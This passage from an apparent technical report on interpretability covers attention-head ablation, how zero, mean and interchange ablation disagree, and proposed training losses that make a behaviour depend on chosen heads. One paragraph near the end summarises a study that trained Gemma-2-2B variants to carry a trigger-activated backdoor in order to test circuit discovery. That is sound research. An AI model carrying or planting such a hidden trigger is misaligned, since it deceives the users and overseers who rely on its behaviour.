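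Controls from the same layers matter because some layers are fragile throughout. In models of about a billion parameters, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that removing any five first-layer heads was destructive, so results there depended heavily on which control set was drawn. A summary can mislead even when it covers many control sets. In one comparison, ten sets changed accuracy by an average of −0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5.1, and the study converts this into a specificity of 34 to 1. That ratio is unstable because its denominator is so close to zero. The plain difference, reported with its spread, is more informative.

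Huang's figures average the effects of single ablations, so they measure whether each head is necessary on its own and could miss heads in an OR-like arrangement, where any one of several heads is enough. The five selected heads were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. They include none of the four induction heads in the IOI circuit, although the task is a standard test of induction. Conditional co-ablation, described in the previous section, is meant to find heads that single ablations miss.

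### Damage to other tasks

A head that every task requires would pass all of these checks. To test for this, Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The selected heads had an average difference of 0.139, compared with 0.011 for random sets, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The heads selected in DistilGPT2 did pass this test. Addition is a poor comparison task, though, since GPT-2 small can't do it.

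Vaidyanathan and colleagues use several comparison tasks and combine the results into a score they call net:

$$\text{Net}(D) = \min\{1, \text{Nec}(D)\} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} \max\{0, \text{Nec}_j(D)\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of other tasks and $\text{Nec}_j$ is the damage to task $j$. If removing some heads destroys 90% of the target behaviour and 80% of each other task, net is only 0.1. The limits in the formula prevent a method from gaining credit for excessive damage to the target, or from offsetting harm to one task with an improvement on another.

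They scored several ways of choosing heads on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. EAP-IG estimates each head's effect from gradients. MAttr learns a ranking of heads by ablating everything outside the chosen set. Their own method, JuntaLearner, learns a ranking by ablating sets of heads together. Each score below is an average over sets of different sizes, with more weight on small ones.

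| Method | Necessity | Sufficiency | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, default settings | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Single-head ablation | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

A negative net score means removing the heads did more harm to the other tasks than to the target. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on necessity in four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative in three because it kept selecting the same heads for different tasks. MAttr and JuntaLearner each did best on the property their training rewarded. MAttr was ahead on sufficiency in eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, and JuntaLearner was ahead on necessity in twelve. On average, ablating heads in sets gave almost no advantage over ranking them one at a time, so the large distortion in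 the IOI name movers is not typical of all these tasks.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani compared circuits with random controls in five ordinary models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their circuits contain MLPs as well as heads, and each control set $R$ has the same number of heads and MLPs as the circuit $S$. Their version of necessity subtracts the damage that the control does:

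$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)} .$$

The score was clearly positive for five of the six tasks. It was low for the other, judging whether logical expressions are true or false, where some models started not far above chance. The score averaged 0.56 for circuits selected by EAP-IG but only 0.11 for those selected by RelP, another gradient-based method, so how clearly a circuit beats a random control depends heavily on which method selects the circuit.

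Few of these circuits were specific to their task. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Shared MLPs explain much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six EAP-IG circuits were MLPs. The result therefore casts more doubt on circuits that include whole MLPs than on small sets of heads.

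Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through its original training. The necessity of a large IOI circuit was between 50% and 70% for most of training, then fell to between 9% and 13% after a final phase on curated data. Ordinary training can therefore weaken a model's dependence on a circuit, so a test result applies only to the version of the model tested.

Narrow tasks can give much cleaner results. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ablated each of their 75 copying circuits in Pythia models, accuracy fell to 0.0% in 69 cases and 0.44% in the other six. So some ordinary models already depend on a circuit for a narrow task, although accuracy on that task can't show what else the ablation disrupted. A later section covers necessity results after targeted training.

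### Why ablation methods disagree

Zero, mean and interchange ablation can lead to different conclusions about whether a head is necessary. Suppose a head always adds 1.5 to the logit of "true" relative to "false", and adds another 0.5 when the statement is true or subtracts 0.5 when it is false. The rest of the model contributes −1.2, so for a true statement the intact model has a logit difference of 0.8 and answers correctly.

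| Ablation | Head's contribution | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.8 | true |
| Zero | 0 | −1.2 | false |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.3 | true |
| Interchange | 1.0 | −0.2 | false |

The head is individually necessary under zero and interchange ablation but not under mean ablation. Mean ablation keeps the constant preference for "true". Zero ablation removes that preference, and interchange ablation partly offsets it.

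Interchange ablation can also make an OR-like pair of heads look AND-like. If two heads each add 2 in favour of "Mary", zero-ablating one leaves 2 and the model still answers correctly. Under interchange ablation, the same head contributes −2 and cancels the other one, so the behaviour fails even though the remaining head could produce it alone. If a trained model fails under interchange ablation, an alternative pathway may therefore still remain. Zero or mean ablation can test whether the other heads succeed when the ablated head no longer opposes them.

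These differences may matter less for large circuits. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, and the accuracy drops had a correlation of 0.97 with those under zero ablation. The average necessity of the EAP-IG circuits changed only from 0.56 to 0.59. Their comparison doesn't cover interchange, and small sets of heads may behave differently, as the conflicting results in *Thinking Sparks!* suggest. The choice of method probably affects sufficiency scores more, because they require ablating everything outside the chosen set. With three designated heads in GPT-2 small, a sufficiency test replaces the outputs of the other 141 heads, while a necessity test replaces only three.

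Researchers can also leave a head in place and block only its attention to certain positions. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that, in one model, blocking the induction pattern did more harm than removing the heads. This may be because a head whose usual target is blocked still attends elsewhere and writes misleading information into the residual stream.

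### Attention patterns and reliance

Attention patterns can help identify the heads a model relies on, and measuring them takes less computation than ablating heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tested this in models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters trained with equal amounts of compute. Ablating the 2% of heads in each layer with the strongest induction pattern lowered in-context learning scores, which measure how well a model uses examples in its prompt, more than ablating the same number of random heads. However, the strength of the pattern does not measure how much the model relies on it. In the two smaller models, a modified training curriculum shifted the induction pattern towards earlier layers, yet final performance stayed close to that of ordinary training.

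A head with a weak induction pattern can also be the most important one. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) ablated each second-layer head of a small transformer in turn. Only the ablation of head 4 caused a large loss, although that head barely attended more to the correct token than to the incorrect ones. Further ablations showed that, among the remaining heads, those with stronger induction patterns were more important. The paper's interpretation is that head 4 routes essential information while the others match the pattern. In this report's terms, the model would need head 4 and at least some of the others, which can partly replace one another.

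Xu found a similar division in a 124-million-parameter model that solved 16.1% of the copying prompts. Ablating three induction heads and three previous-token heads together lowered this to 0.85%, while ablating a matched random set lowered it to 10.6%. Removing any one of the induction heads lowered the score by 5 to 10 percentage points, but removing any one of the previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1. Xu counts the previous-token heads as false positives in a search for induction heads. However, an induction circuit normally needs a previous-token head, so the small effect of removing each one could also mean that the three can replace one another. Only ablating just these three together would show which explanation is right.

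## Objectives that penalise alternative pathways and ablate components at random

Sufficiency and necessity describe a finished model, but a training procedure can also use them as losses. It ablates some heads, checks the model's answer, and updates the weights to bring the next result closer to the desired one. Literature searches found no study that fine-tunes a language model with both a penalty on alternative pathways and random ablation. The objective in this section therefore combines published parts, most of them from work on frozen models, and its effect on a real language model is unknown.

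### The four terms

Let $f_\theta(\cdot \mid x; A)$ be the next-token distribution that a model with weights $\theta$ gives on prompt $x$ when the components in $A$ are ablated. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $D$ the designated heads and $y$ the correct answer. The terms are

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{task}} &= \mathbb{E}_x\left[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x; \varnothing)\right] \\
L_{\text{suf}} &= \mathbb{E}_{x,R}\left[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x; R)\right] \\
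L_{\text{nec}} &= \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(u_x \parallel f_\theta(\cdot \mid x; D)\big)\right] \\
L_{\text{keep}} &= \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[D_{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x') \parallel f_\theta(\cdot \mid x'; \varnothing)\big)\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

and training minimises $L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{suf}} + \beta L_{\text{nec}} + \gamma L_{\text{keep}}$. Here $R$ is a random set of components outside $D$, drawn afresh at every step, $u_x$ is the distribution a model would give if it didn't know the answer, and $x'$ is text unrelated to the task.

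None of the terms is enough alone. The task loss rewards correct answers however the model produces them, and in the fine-tuning experiments of Chhabra and colleagues it brought extra heads into the circuit. The sufficiency term makes the designated heads learn the task, because the other components are often ablated. But it never ablates the designated heads, so it doesn't limit what the model can do without them. A model that can no longer do the task at all satisfies the necessity term. The original model already satisfies the KL term perfectly, so training on that term alone changes nothing.

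The random set $R$ can include everything outside $D$ only if $D$ forms a complete route from input to answer. The three primary name movers of the IOI circuit don't form one, so researchers would have to designate heads for every step of the task or exempt the earlier steps from ablation. The MLPs need similar care, since IOI depends on them too.

The KL term can also replace the task loss on the task's own prompts, which keeps the model from becoming far more confident than before. Senthil Kumar also trains towards the original output distribution, because a loss on the correct label would let the adapter relearn the answer through any surviving path. A high task score can hide large changes in the output distribution. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, compared circuits for IOI in GPT-2. The circuit from DiscoGP, an earlier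 method, had a logit difference of 8.75 and 93.1% accuracy, but its KL divergence from the base model was 6.69. The circuit from Edge Pruning, another earlier method, had a logit difference of 3.62, 95.2% accuracy and a divergence of 0.17.

The KL and necessity terms partly conflict. The backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, so the KL term preserves this ability while the necessity term removes it on IOI prompts. A model could satisfy both by learning to recognise the IOI templates and disabling the backups only there. Necessity would then be high on the training templates but would not hold on a reworded prompt.

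### A model with two heads

The effect of each term is easiest to see in a model small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the correct output is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest. The designated head, $a$, moves the output towards the correct answer by an amount $a$, and the other head, $b$, moves it by $b$. The output is then $a + b$ in the direction of the correct answer, and the target in that direction is always 1. The loss is the squared error, so a model that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart does best by outputting 0.

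With the task loss alone, every pair with $a + b = 1$ is equally good. Gradient descent from zero gives $a = b = 1/2$, because the two heads always receive the same gradient.

Now let training ablate $b$ with probability $p$. The expected loss is

$$(1-p)(a+b-1)^2 + p(a-1)^2 .$$

For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, this is zero only at $a = 1$, $b = 0$. Head $a$ has to be correct alone, so $b$ must contribute nothing.

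The result changes completely if training ablates both heads independently with probability 0.5 and still rewards the correct answer. The expected loss is then

$$\tfrac14\left[(a+b-1)^2 + (a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2 + 1\right],$$

which is lowest at $a = b = 2/3$. The intact model overshoots at 4/3, while either head alone gives 2/3. The loss is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for $a = 1$, $b = 0$, so random ablation of every component creates backups. Dropout spreads behaviour in the same way.

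Even occasional ablation of the designated head does this. If training ablates $a$ with probability $q$ and $b$ with probability $p$, always asking for the correct answer, the optimum has

$$b = \frac{q}{1-(1-p)(1-q)} .$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, $b$ is about 0.18 and $a$ is about 0.91. A procedure meant to concentrate a behaviour in a designated head must therefore never reward a correct answer when that head is missing.

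A head may also be unable to do the whole job. Suppose $a$ can't exceed 0.8. Randomly ablating $b$ then leaves $b = 0.2$ for every $p$ below 1, because $b$ only receives a gradient on the steps where it is present, and on those steps it closes the gap. Reducing it takes an explicit pathway penalty $\lambda b^2$. The loss becomes $(b - 0.2)^2 + \lambda b^2$, with the solution

$$b = \frac{0.2}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \text{error} = 1 - (0.8 + b) = \frac{0.2\lambda}{1+\lambda} .$$

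| Training | $a$ | $b$ | Intact output | Output without $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only, from zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| $b$ ablated at random | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both ablated, probability 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| $a \le 0.8$, $b$ ablated at random | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| $a \le 0.8$, penalty $\lambda = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| $a \le 0.8$, penalty $\lambda = 9$ | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

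A larger penalty shrinks the alternative pathway but makes the intact model's answer worse, and in the limit the model loses exactly the 0.2 that the designated head can't supply. How much it loses depends on the capacity of the chosen heads, so it is worth estimating that capacity first. Singh and colleagues in effect did this by training their small transformer with one second-layer head at a time.

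### Why the necessity term should aim at chance

In the toy model, ablating $a$ leaves an output of $b$. A necessity term that aims at the uninformed output of 0 is therefore $\beta b^2$, the same expression as the pathway penalty. One might instead reward the model for being as wrong as possible without $a$, but this fails. The loss would be

$$(a+b-1)^2 - \beta(b-1)^2,$$

which has no minimum. With $b = -100$ and $a = 101$, the intact model is exactly right, the ablated model is wildly wrong, and more extreme values score better still. Training has not removed the alternative pathway in this case. It has made head $b$ argue for the wrong answer and head $a$ outweigh it.

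Adding the sufficiency term helps only partly. If training also ablates $b$ half the time, the loss has a minimum as long as $\beta$ is below 0.25. At $\beta = 0.1$ the minimum is at $a = 4/3$, $b = -2/3$, so $b$ still opposes the correct answer.

A reliably wrong answer also carries as much information as a reliably right one. If a model without its designated heads always picks "John" when "Mary" is correct, some other component must carry information about which name is correct. A model without that information would perform at chance.

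In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to stop GPT-2 small from producing toxic text. As one baseline, they fine-tuned it only to have a high loss on toxic posts. The loss on held-out toxic text rose from 4.95 to 21.34, but the loss on ordinary web text also rose, from 4.26 to 15.29. Giving equal probability to all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens would produce a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$, so the model had become much worse than a uniform guess on both kinds of text.

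A second baseline added a term for ordinary text, much like $L_{\text{keep}}$. The loss on ordinary text stayed at 4.24, while the loss on toxic text reached 11.82, still higher than a uniform guess would give. But on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage, the loss rose from 4.62 to 7.40, so the extra term protected little beyond the kind of text it covered. Li and colleagues wanted to remove a behaviour outright, whereas a necessity term only has to remove it when the designated heads are missing, but an unlimited penalty would still push the shared weights in the same direction.

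For IOI, one way to build $u_x$ is to average the probabilities of the two names in the original distribution. If the original model gives "Mary" 0.49 and "John" 0.01, $u_x$ gives each of them 0.25 and leaves the probability of every other word unchanged. The ablated model should then still predict a name, but without favouring either one. Once its output matches $u_x$, the gradient of the necessity term is zero.

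The target also has to fit the type of ablation. Zeroing $a$ in the toy model removes its information, and so does mean ablation, because its contributions average to zero over the two kinds of prompt. Interchange ablation inserts the value from a prompt with the opposite answer, so $a$ becomes $-a$ and the output becomes $b - a$. Asking for an output of 0 would then give

$$(a+b-1)^2 + (b-a)^2,$$

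which is lowest at $a = b = 1/2$. The necessity term would have trained in the very alternative pathway that it was supposed to remove. Under interchange, a model that relies entirely on $a$ should give the matched prompt's answer, so the correct target is −1. This yields $a = 1$, $b = 0$.

Mistakes in the ablation code matter more in training than in analysis, because the weights adapt to whatever intervention the code performs. If training used the misplaced ablation that *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* documents, the model would learn to depend on something other than the designated head.

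### A backup that is active only when the head is missing

So far, $b$ has contributed the same amount whether or not $a$ is present. Suppose instead that $b$ contributes nothing while $a$ works and an amount $c$ when $a$ is missing. With $a = 1$, the task loss is zero. The sufficiency term is also zero for every ablation probability, because removing a head that contributes nothing has no effect. The pathway penalty is zero if researchers compute it in the intact model. All three terms can therefore be zero even when $c = 1$, which makes $b$ a complete backup for $a$.

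Only the necessity term constrains $c$. When $a$ is ablated, the output is $c$, and the term adds $\beta c^2$ to the loss, which drives $c$ to zero. Without this term, random ablation outside the designated heads can produce a model that passes a sufficiency test perfectly but performs just as well when the designated heads are ablated.

The IOI backups that Gong and colleagues measured fall between these two versions of $b$, so penalising their intact contribution would act on only part of the pathway.

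Ahmad and colleagues object to measuring backups at a single ablation value, and their objection can also apply to training at a single value. If the backup's contribution is $k(1-a')$, where $a'$ is the current output of the designated head, then forcing the contribution to zero at $a' = 0$ makes $k$ zero, which removes the backup at every other value too. If the contribution is nonlinear, training at zero constrains only that point. The backup could then contribute nothing when the head's output is exactly zero, a value it rarely takes naturally, and still compensate when the head is only weakened. Measuring the trained model at several intermediate values would reveal this.

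### Necessity for each of several heads

The term $L_{\text{nec}}$ ablates all of $D$ at once. It would have had almost nothing to correct in Xu's four first-layer heads, which were necessary as a group but not one by one. If researchers want every head to be individually necessary, they need a further term that ablates the heads one at a time:

$$L_{\text{ind}} = \sum_{h \in D} \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(u_x \parallel f_\theta(\cdot \mid x; \{h\})\big)\right].$$

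Whether a model can satisfy it depends on how the heads combine. Let two designated heads add their outputs, so that the model computes $a_1 + a_2$. Removing $a_1$ should leave 0, which requires $a_2 = 0$, and the reverse holds as well. Minimising

$$(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2 + \beta(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$$

gives each head $1/(2+\beta)$. At $\beta = 1$ the intact output is only 2/3, and removing one head still leaves 1/3. The model has lost accuracy, and neither head has become fully necessary.

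If the output is instead the product $a_1 a_2$, setting both heads to 1 gives the correct answer, and removing either one gives 0. A previous-token head and an induction head interact in roughly this way, so they are good candidates for training each head to be necessary. The three primary name movers in IOI are poor candidates because their contributions add together. It would make more sense to designate one of them, or to require only that the group as a whole be necessary.

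Additive heads can satisfy the individual terms if a third component pushes against the correct answer. If that component contributes $r = -1$ and the heads contribute $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, the intact output is 1, and removing either head gives 0. But removing both gives −1, a reliably wrong answer, which shows that the third component also carries information about which answer is correct. The joint necessity term penalises this solution, so $L_{\text{ind}}$ should be added to $L_{\text{nec}}$ and not replace it. The sufficiency term is less dependable here. Ablating the third component raises the output to 2, which squared error penalises but a log-probability loss would reward as a more confident correct answer.

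### Similar losses on frozen weights

Methods that learn a mask already use much of this objective. They leave the model's weights unchanged and learn a number for each component or edge that determines how much of its output gets through. Kadem and Zheng describe an early version from 2019, in which Voita and colleagues learned masks over heads during training, with a penalty that favoured using fewer heads. There, training determined which heads were kept, whereas here researchers choose them in advance.

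| Study | Masked units | Success without the rest | Failure without the set | Protection for other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | edges | no | yes, unlimited | loss on ordinary text |
| Haider and colleagues | blocks, heads, neurons | yes | no | none |
| Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating* | heads | yes | no | none |
| Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* | heads, neurons | yes | yes, aimed at chance | other facts and question formats |

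Li and colleagues searched for a cut, a set of edges whose removal disables a behaviour. They minimised the loss on ordinary text minus $\alpha$ times the loss on toxic text, plus a penalty for each ablated edge. The resulting mask removed 12 of the 11,611 edges in GPT-2 small. The average toxicity score fell from 0.944 to 0.567 on the prompts that had drawn the most toxic continuations, while the loss on ordinary text rose only from 4.26 to 4.28. The toxic-text term is unlimited but did little damage here, probably because a mask can only remove connections. With trainable weights, the same term produced the losses above 10.8 described earlier.

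Haider and colleagues' loss is close to the sufficiency term. A gate on each node mixes its normal value with its value on a corrupted prompt, and training minimises the KL divergence from the base model, a penalty for preferring the wrong answer, and the expected number of open gates. The gates are random variables that are often exactly 0 or 1, so each training step ablates a random set of nodes, with learned probabilities. For IOI, the method kept 34 of GPT-2's 144 heads and half of its MLP blocks, with 95.8% accuracy.

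They avoid replacing activations with zeros or means because pruning may then find a new solution instead of the model's own. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the solution, but the concern also applies to its necessity term. A model could learn to treat a zeroed head as a signal and fail only then, so the final test should include a type of ablation that training did not use.

A mask trained only for sufficiency doesn't identify necessary heads. Nam and colleagues fitted gates between 0 and 1 to every head in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ordinary next-token prediction on three kinds of task. They fitted the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. They call a head facilitating if its gate stays open despite the push towards 0, and describe such heads as likely necessary.

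Repeating the fit with ten random seeds undermines that description. On syntax questions in Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.4% were in all ten. Whether most of these heads were necessary therefore depended on which other heads the same run had closed. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient sub-circuits with little overlap. Mathematical reasoning depended on a more stable set, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating in every run.

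The loss used by Elhelo and colleagues comes closest to the full objective. They asked whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each way of asking about it. For each combination of a fact and a question format, such as the capital of France as an open question, they trained a mask over all heads and MLP neurons to minimise

$$L_{\text{nec}} + L_{\text{suf}} + L_{\text{spec}} + \beta L_{\text{spar}} .$$

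To compute their necessity term, they zero the selected components and take the squared difference between the correct answer's probability and a chance level $\tau$. They set $\tau$ to 0 for free answers, 0.25 for multiple choice and 0.5 for binary questions. In the last two cases, another term raises the total probability of the wrong options to $1 - \tau$, so that the model still responds in the required format. Because the loss compares probabilities, it can't exceed 1, whereas a log-loss that training maximises has no upper limit.

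For the sufficiency term, which works differently from random ablation, Elhelo and colleagues replace "France" in the prompt with placeholder tokens, insert the selected components' values from the original prompt, and require the correct answer to regain its former probability. The specificity term, $L_{\text{spec}}$, requires other facts in the same format and the same fact in other formats to keep their probabilities when the selected components are missing. $L_{\text{keep}}$ covers only the intact model, so researchers who want the ablation itself to be selective would have to add a similar term. The sparsity term, $L_{\text{spar}}$, keeps the selection small.

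They tested the masks on new phrasings in four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. In OLMo-2-7B, for facts about countries' official languages, zeroing the selected components lowered accuracy on the target combination by 29% to 89% of its original value. Accuracy on other facts and formats changed by at most 8%. Inserting the components' values into corrupted prompts restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. Where accuracy fell by only 29%, the selected components were far from fully necessary. This is expected because a mask can only select existing components.

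These results also show that the effect of a necessity term could be narrow. The model relied on different components for the same fact in different question formats, so training on one format may leave the pathways for other formats intact. Letting the model reason in writing before answering largely restored the accuracy lost on direct answers, so a head that is necessary for a one-word answer may not be necessary when the model can write out intermediate steps.

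Learning a mask can't remove redundant pathways, and training that only restricts where a new behaviour forms doesn't necessarily remove them either. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) trained versions of Gemma-2-2B to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The training confined the behaviour to a chosen group of latents (the adapter's internal dimensions) in every adapted module, but keeping only these latents reproduced the backdoor in just two of eleven models.

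All eleven did have a smaller circuit drawn entirely from the chosen group. In a search restricted to that group, the backdoor worked almost every time with the first 10 to 30 latents and less often as the search added more. Some of the chosen latents therefore suppressed the behaviour once the rest of the adapter was gone. The study also found several equivalent circuits, some of which included latents from outside the group. A sufficiency term would have penalised the suppression directly, because it requires the whole chosen group to work while other parts are missing. Removing the equivalent circuits would have required a necessity term.

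### Random or adversarial ablation

The sufficiency term does not specify how to choose the random set $R$. If training ablates each component with probability 0.5, a pathway that needs ten specific components is complete on fewer than one step in a thousand. But if eight other heads can each produce the behaviour in parallel, at least one of them remains on all but 1 in 256 steps, so the designated heads almost never have to produce it without them.

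Drawing a new ablation rate between 0 and 1 at every step is a simple improvement. The chance that all $k$ parallel heads are missing together is then

$$\int_0^1 p^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

or about 11% for eight heads. For the 141 heads outside a designated set of three in GPT-2 small, it is 0.7%, compared with $2^{-141}$ at a fixed rate of one half.

Research on parameter decomposition has gone further into this problem. Its aim is to split a trained network's weights into simple parts and determine which parts each input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents. For every input, small auxiliary networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g$, from 0 for one that can go to 1 for one that must stay. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

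$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \sim \mathcal{U}(0,1),$$

and requires the output to match the original network's. An important subcomponent always stays intact, and an unimportant one takes a random strength between 0 and 1. A penalty on $g$ is necessary because declaring every subcomponent important would reproduce the network perfectly. The designated heads correspond to components with $g = 1$, and everything else to components with $g = 0$, except that here researchers fix these values and train the weights.

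The argument for random masks is that training checks every combination with some probability. One random mask per step was enough in the toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, trains on a language model with both random masks and masks chosen to be as damaging as possible. It finds the damaging masks by using gradient ascent to search for the values of $r$ that move the output furthest from the original.

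They require every subset that contains the important parts to be sufficient, not only the important parts by themselves. In their example, two parts cancel each other, so removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output. They therefore count both parts as important. A test that always ablates everything outside the chosen set would miss the pair.

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and on average 205 subcomponents matter at each token position. Its loss on held-out text was 2.71 originally and 2.84 with random masks. With adversarial masks, the KL divergence from the original model depended on how long the search for those masks ran.

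| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random and adversarial masks can have very different effects even when no single component is a backup or matters much on its own. Suppose 100 components outside the designated heads each shift the logit difference by 0.1, half towards the correct answer and half away from it. Ablating each with probability 0.5 typically changes the total by about 0.5. An adversary can remove all 50 that favour the correct answer and lower the total by 5, enough to overturn a logit difference of 3.56.

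The same calculation suggests that full robustness may be the wrong goal. For the model to withstand such an adversary, training would have to suppress many small contributions, most of which the model probably uses on other text, or make the designated heads strong enough to outweigh them all. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. In their decomposition, the parts of attention layers typically span several heads, so strictly confining a behaviour to a few heads may disrupt computations that those heads perform jointly with others.

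Each search step needs its own forward and backward pass, so a 20-step search adds about twenty passes to every update. It takes less compute to train with random sets at varying rates and save the adversarial search for testing. The search could also run in the opposite direction, ablating the designated heads and then looking for further ablations that restore the correct answer. This would expose a pathway that another component is suppressing, which the necessity term can't detect because the output is already at chance. Either result would need to be reported with the number of search steps, since the same decomposition looks fairly robust at 20 steps and fails completely at 160.

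## Whether a necessary head performs the computation

Ablating a head can show that a behaviour fails without it, but this does not establish that the head carries the behaviour, or that inspecting the head reveals how the model produces it. The case for training a behaviour to depend on designated heads rests on both inferences. Experiments can establish the failure, sometimes with little more damage to ordinary text than ablating other heads causes. When Xu ablated the four first-layer heads that the codeword task needs, the loss on ordinary text rose from 1.706 to 1.823, compared with 1.802 for four other heads in that layer.

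Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, objected to the first of these steps using a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so a lesion study might report a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition and none of them is specific to a game. Checking for damage to other tasks would not have prevented the mistake, since the other two games still start without these transistors.

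### A head that only releases the answer

A head can be necessary even though another component computes the answer. The example below is an argument made here, not an experimental result. A model reads "2 even, 7 odd, 8" and should continue with "even". The last digit is already at the final position, so an MLP there can compute the answer without help from any head. Let it write $c = 1$ for "even" and $c = -1$ for "odd". The designated head responds to prompts that pair numbers with labels, and on all of them it writes $g = 1$. A later MLP combines the two values with a pair of neurons:

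$$y = \max(0,\, c + g - 1) - \max(0,\, g - c - 1).$$

When $g = 1$, the output $y$ equals $c$. Zeroing the head makes $y$ equal 0 for every digit, so the model performs exactly at chance, as the necessity term requires. The head is therefore fully necessary, but nothing in it shows how the model distinguishes even numbers from odd ones.

Mean and interchange ablation would show that this head only supplies a constant. It writes the same value on every prompt of this kind, so both methods replace that value with itself, unless the average includes unrelated text. Real models contain constants that behave like this. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found up to four enormous values among the roughly 40,000 in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B. Setting them to zero lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them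 to their means left it at 68.94%. These values are in the residual stream rather than in a single head, but they show that zero ablation alone can be badly misleading.

A slightly different head withholds the answer under all three methods. Suppose it writes its own copy of the answer, $g = c$, and the later MLP responds only when the two copies agree:

$$y = \max(0,\, c + g - 1) - \max(0,\, -c - g - 1).$$

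The table gives the output on a prompt whose correct answer is 1. In the last row, the head alone supplies the answer.

| What the head writes | Intact | Zero | Mean | Interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant release signal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy that must agree with the MLP's answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The only copy of the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A removal test shows only whether the correct answer disappears, so it can't distinguish the last two rows. The formula for agreement is symmetric, and swapping the MLP's output instead of the head's would also give 0. The model needs both components, and neither determines the answer alone.

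The objective's sufficiency term penalizes both kinds of release signal if the random ablations include the MLP that computes $c$. With $c = 0$, both formulas give 0, so the loss pushes the designated head to supply the answer itself. If training ablates only heads, the output stays correct and the sufficiency term is zero. With a constant signal and zero ablation, the other terms can also be at their minimum, in which case the objective would not change the model.

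This loophole is narrower in IOI. An MLP at the final position can use the names only after a head moves them there, and once the other heads are ablated, only the designated heads can do that. The designated heads could still move both names, and an MLP could then determine which one the model outputs. Researchers can't rule this out by ablating every MLP, because GPT-2 small needs them for IOI.

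Training may well place new computation in MLPs if it can change their weights. Senthil Kumar fitted low-rank adapters to both attention and MLP matrices, and in the four trained IOI models examined, one from each of four families, the largest individual updates were in MLP matrices. Senthil Kumar's ablations cover MLP connections as well as heads. Adapting only the attention matrices would prevent new computation in the MLPs, but the heads could still learn to release an answer that an MLP already computes.

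### Published cases of the same gap

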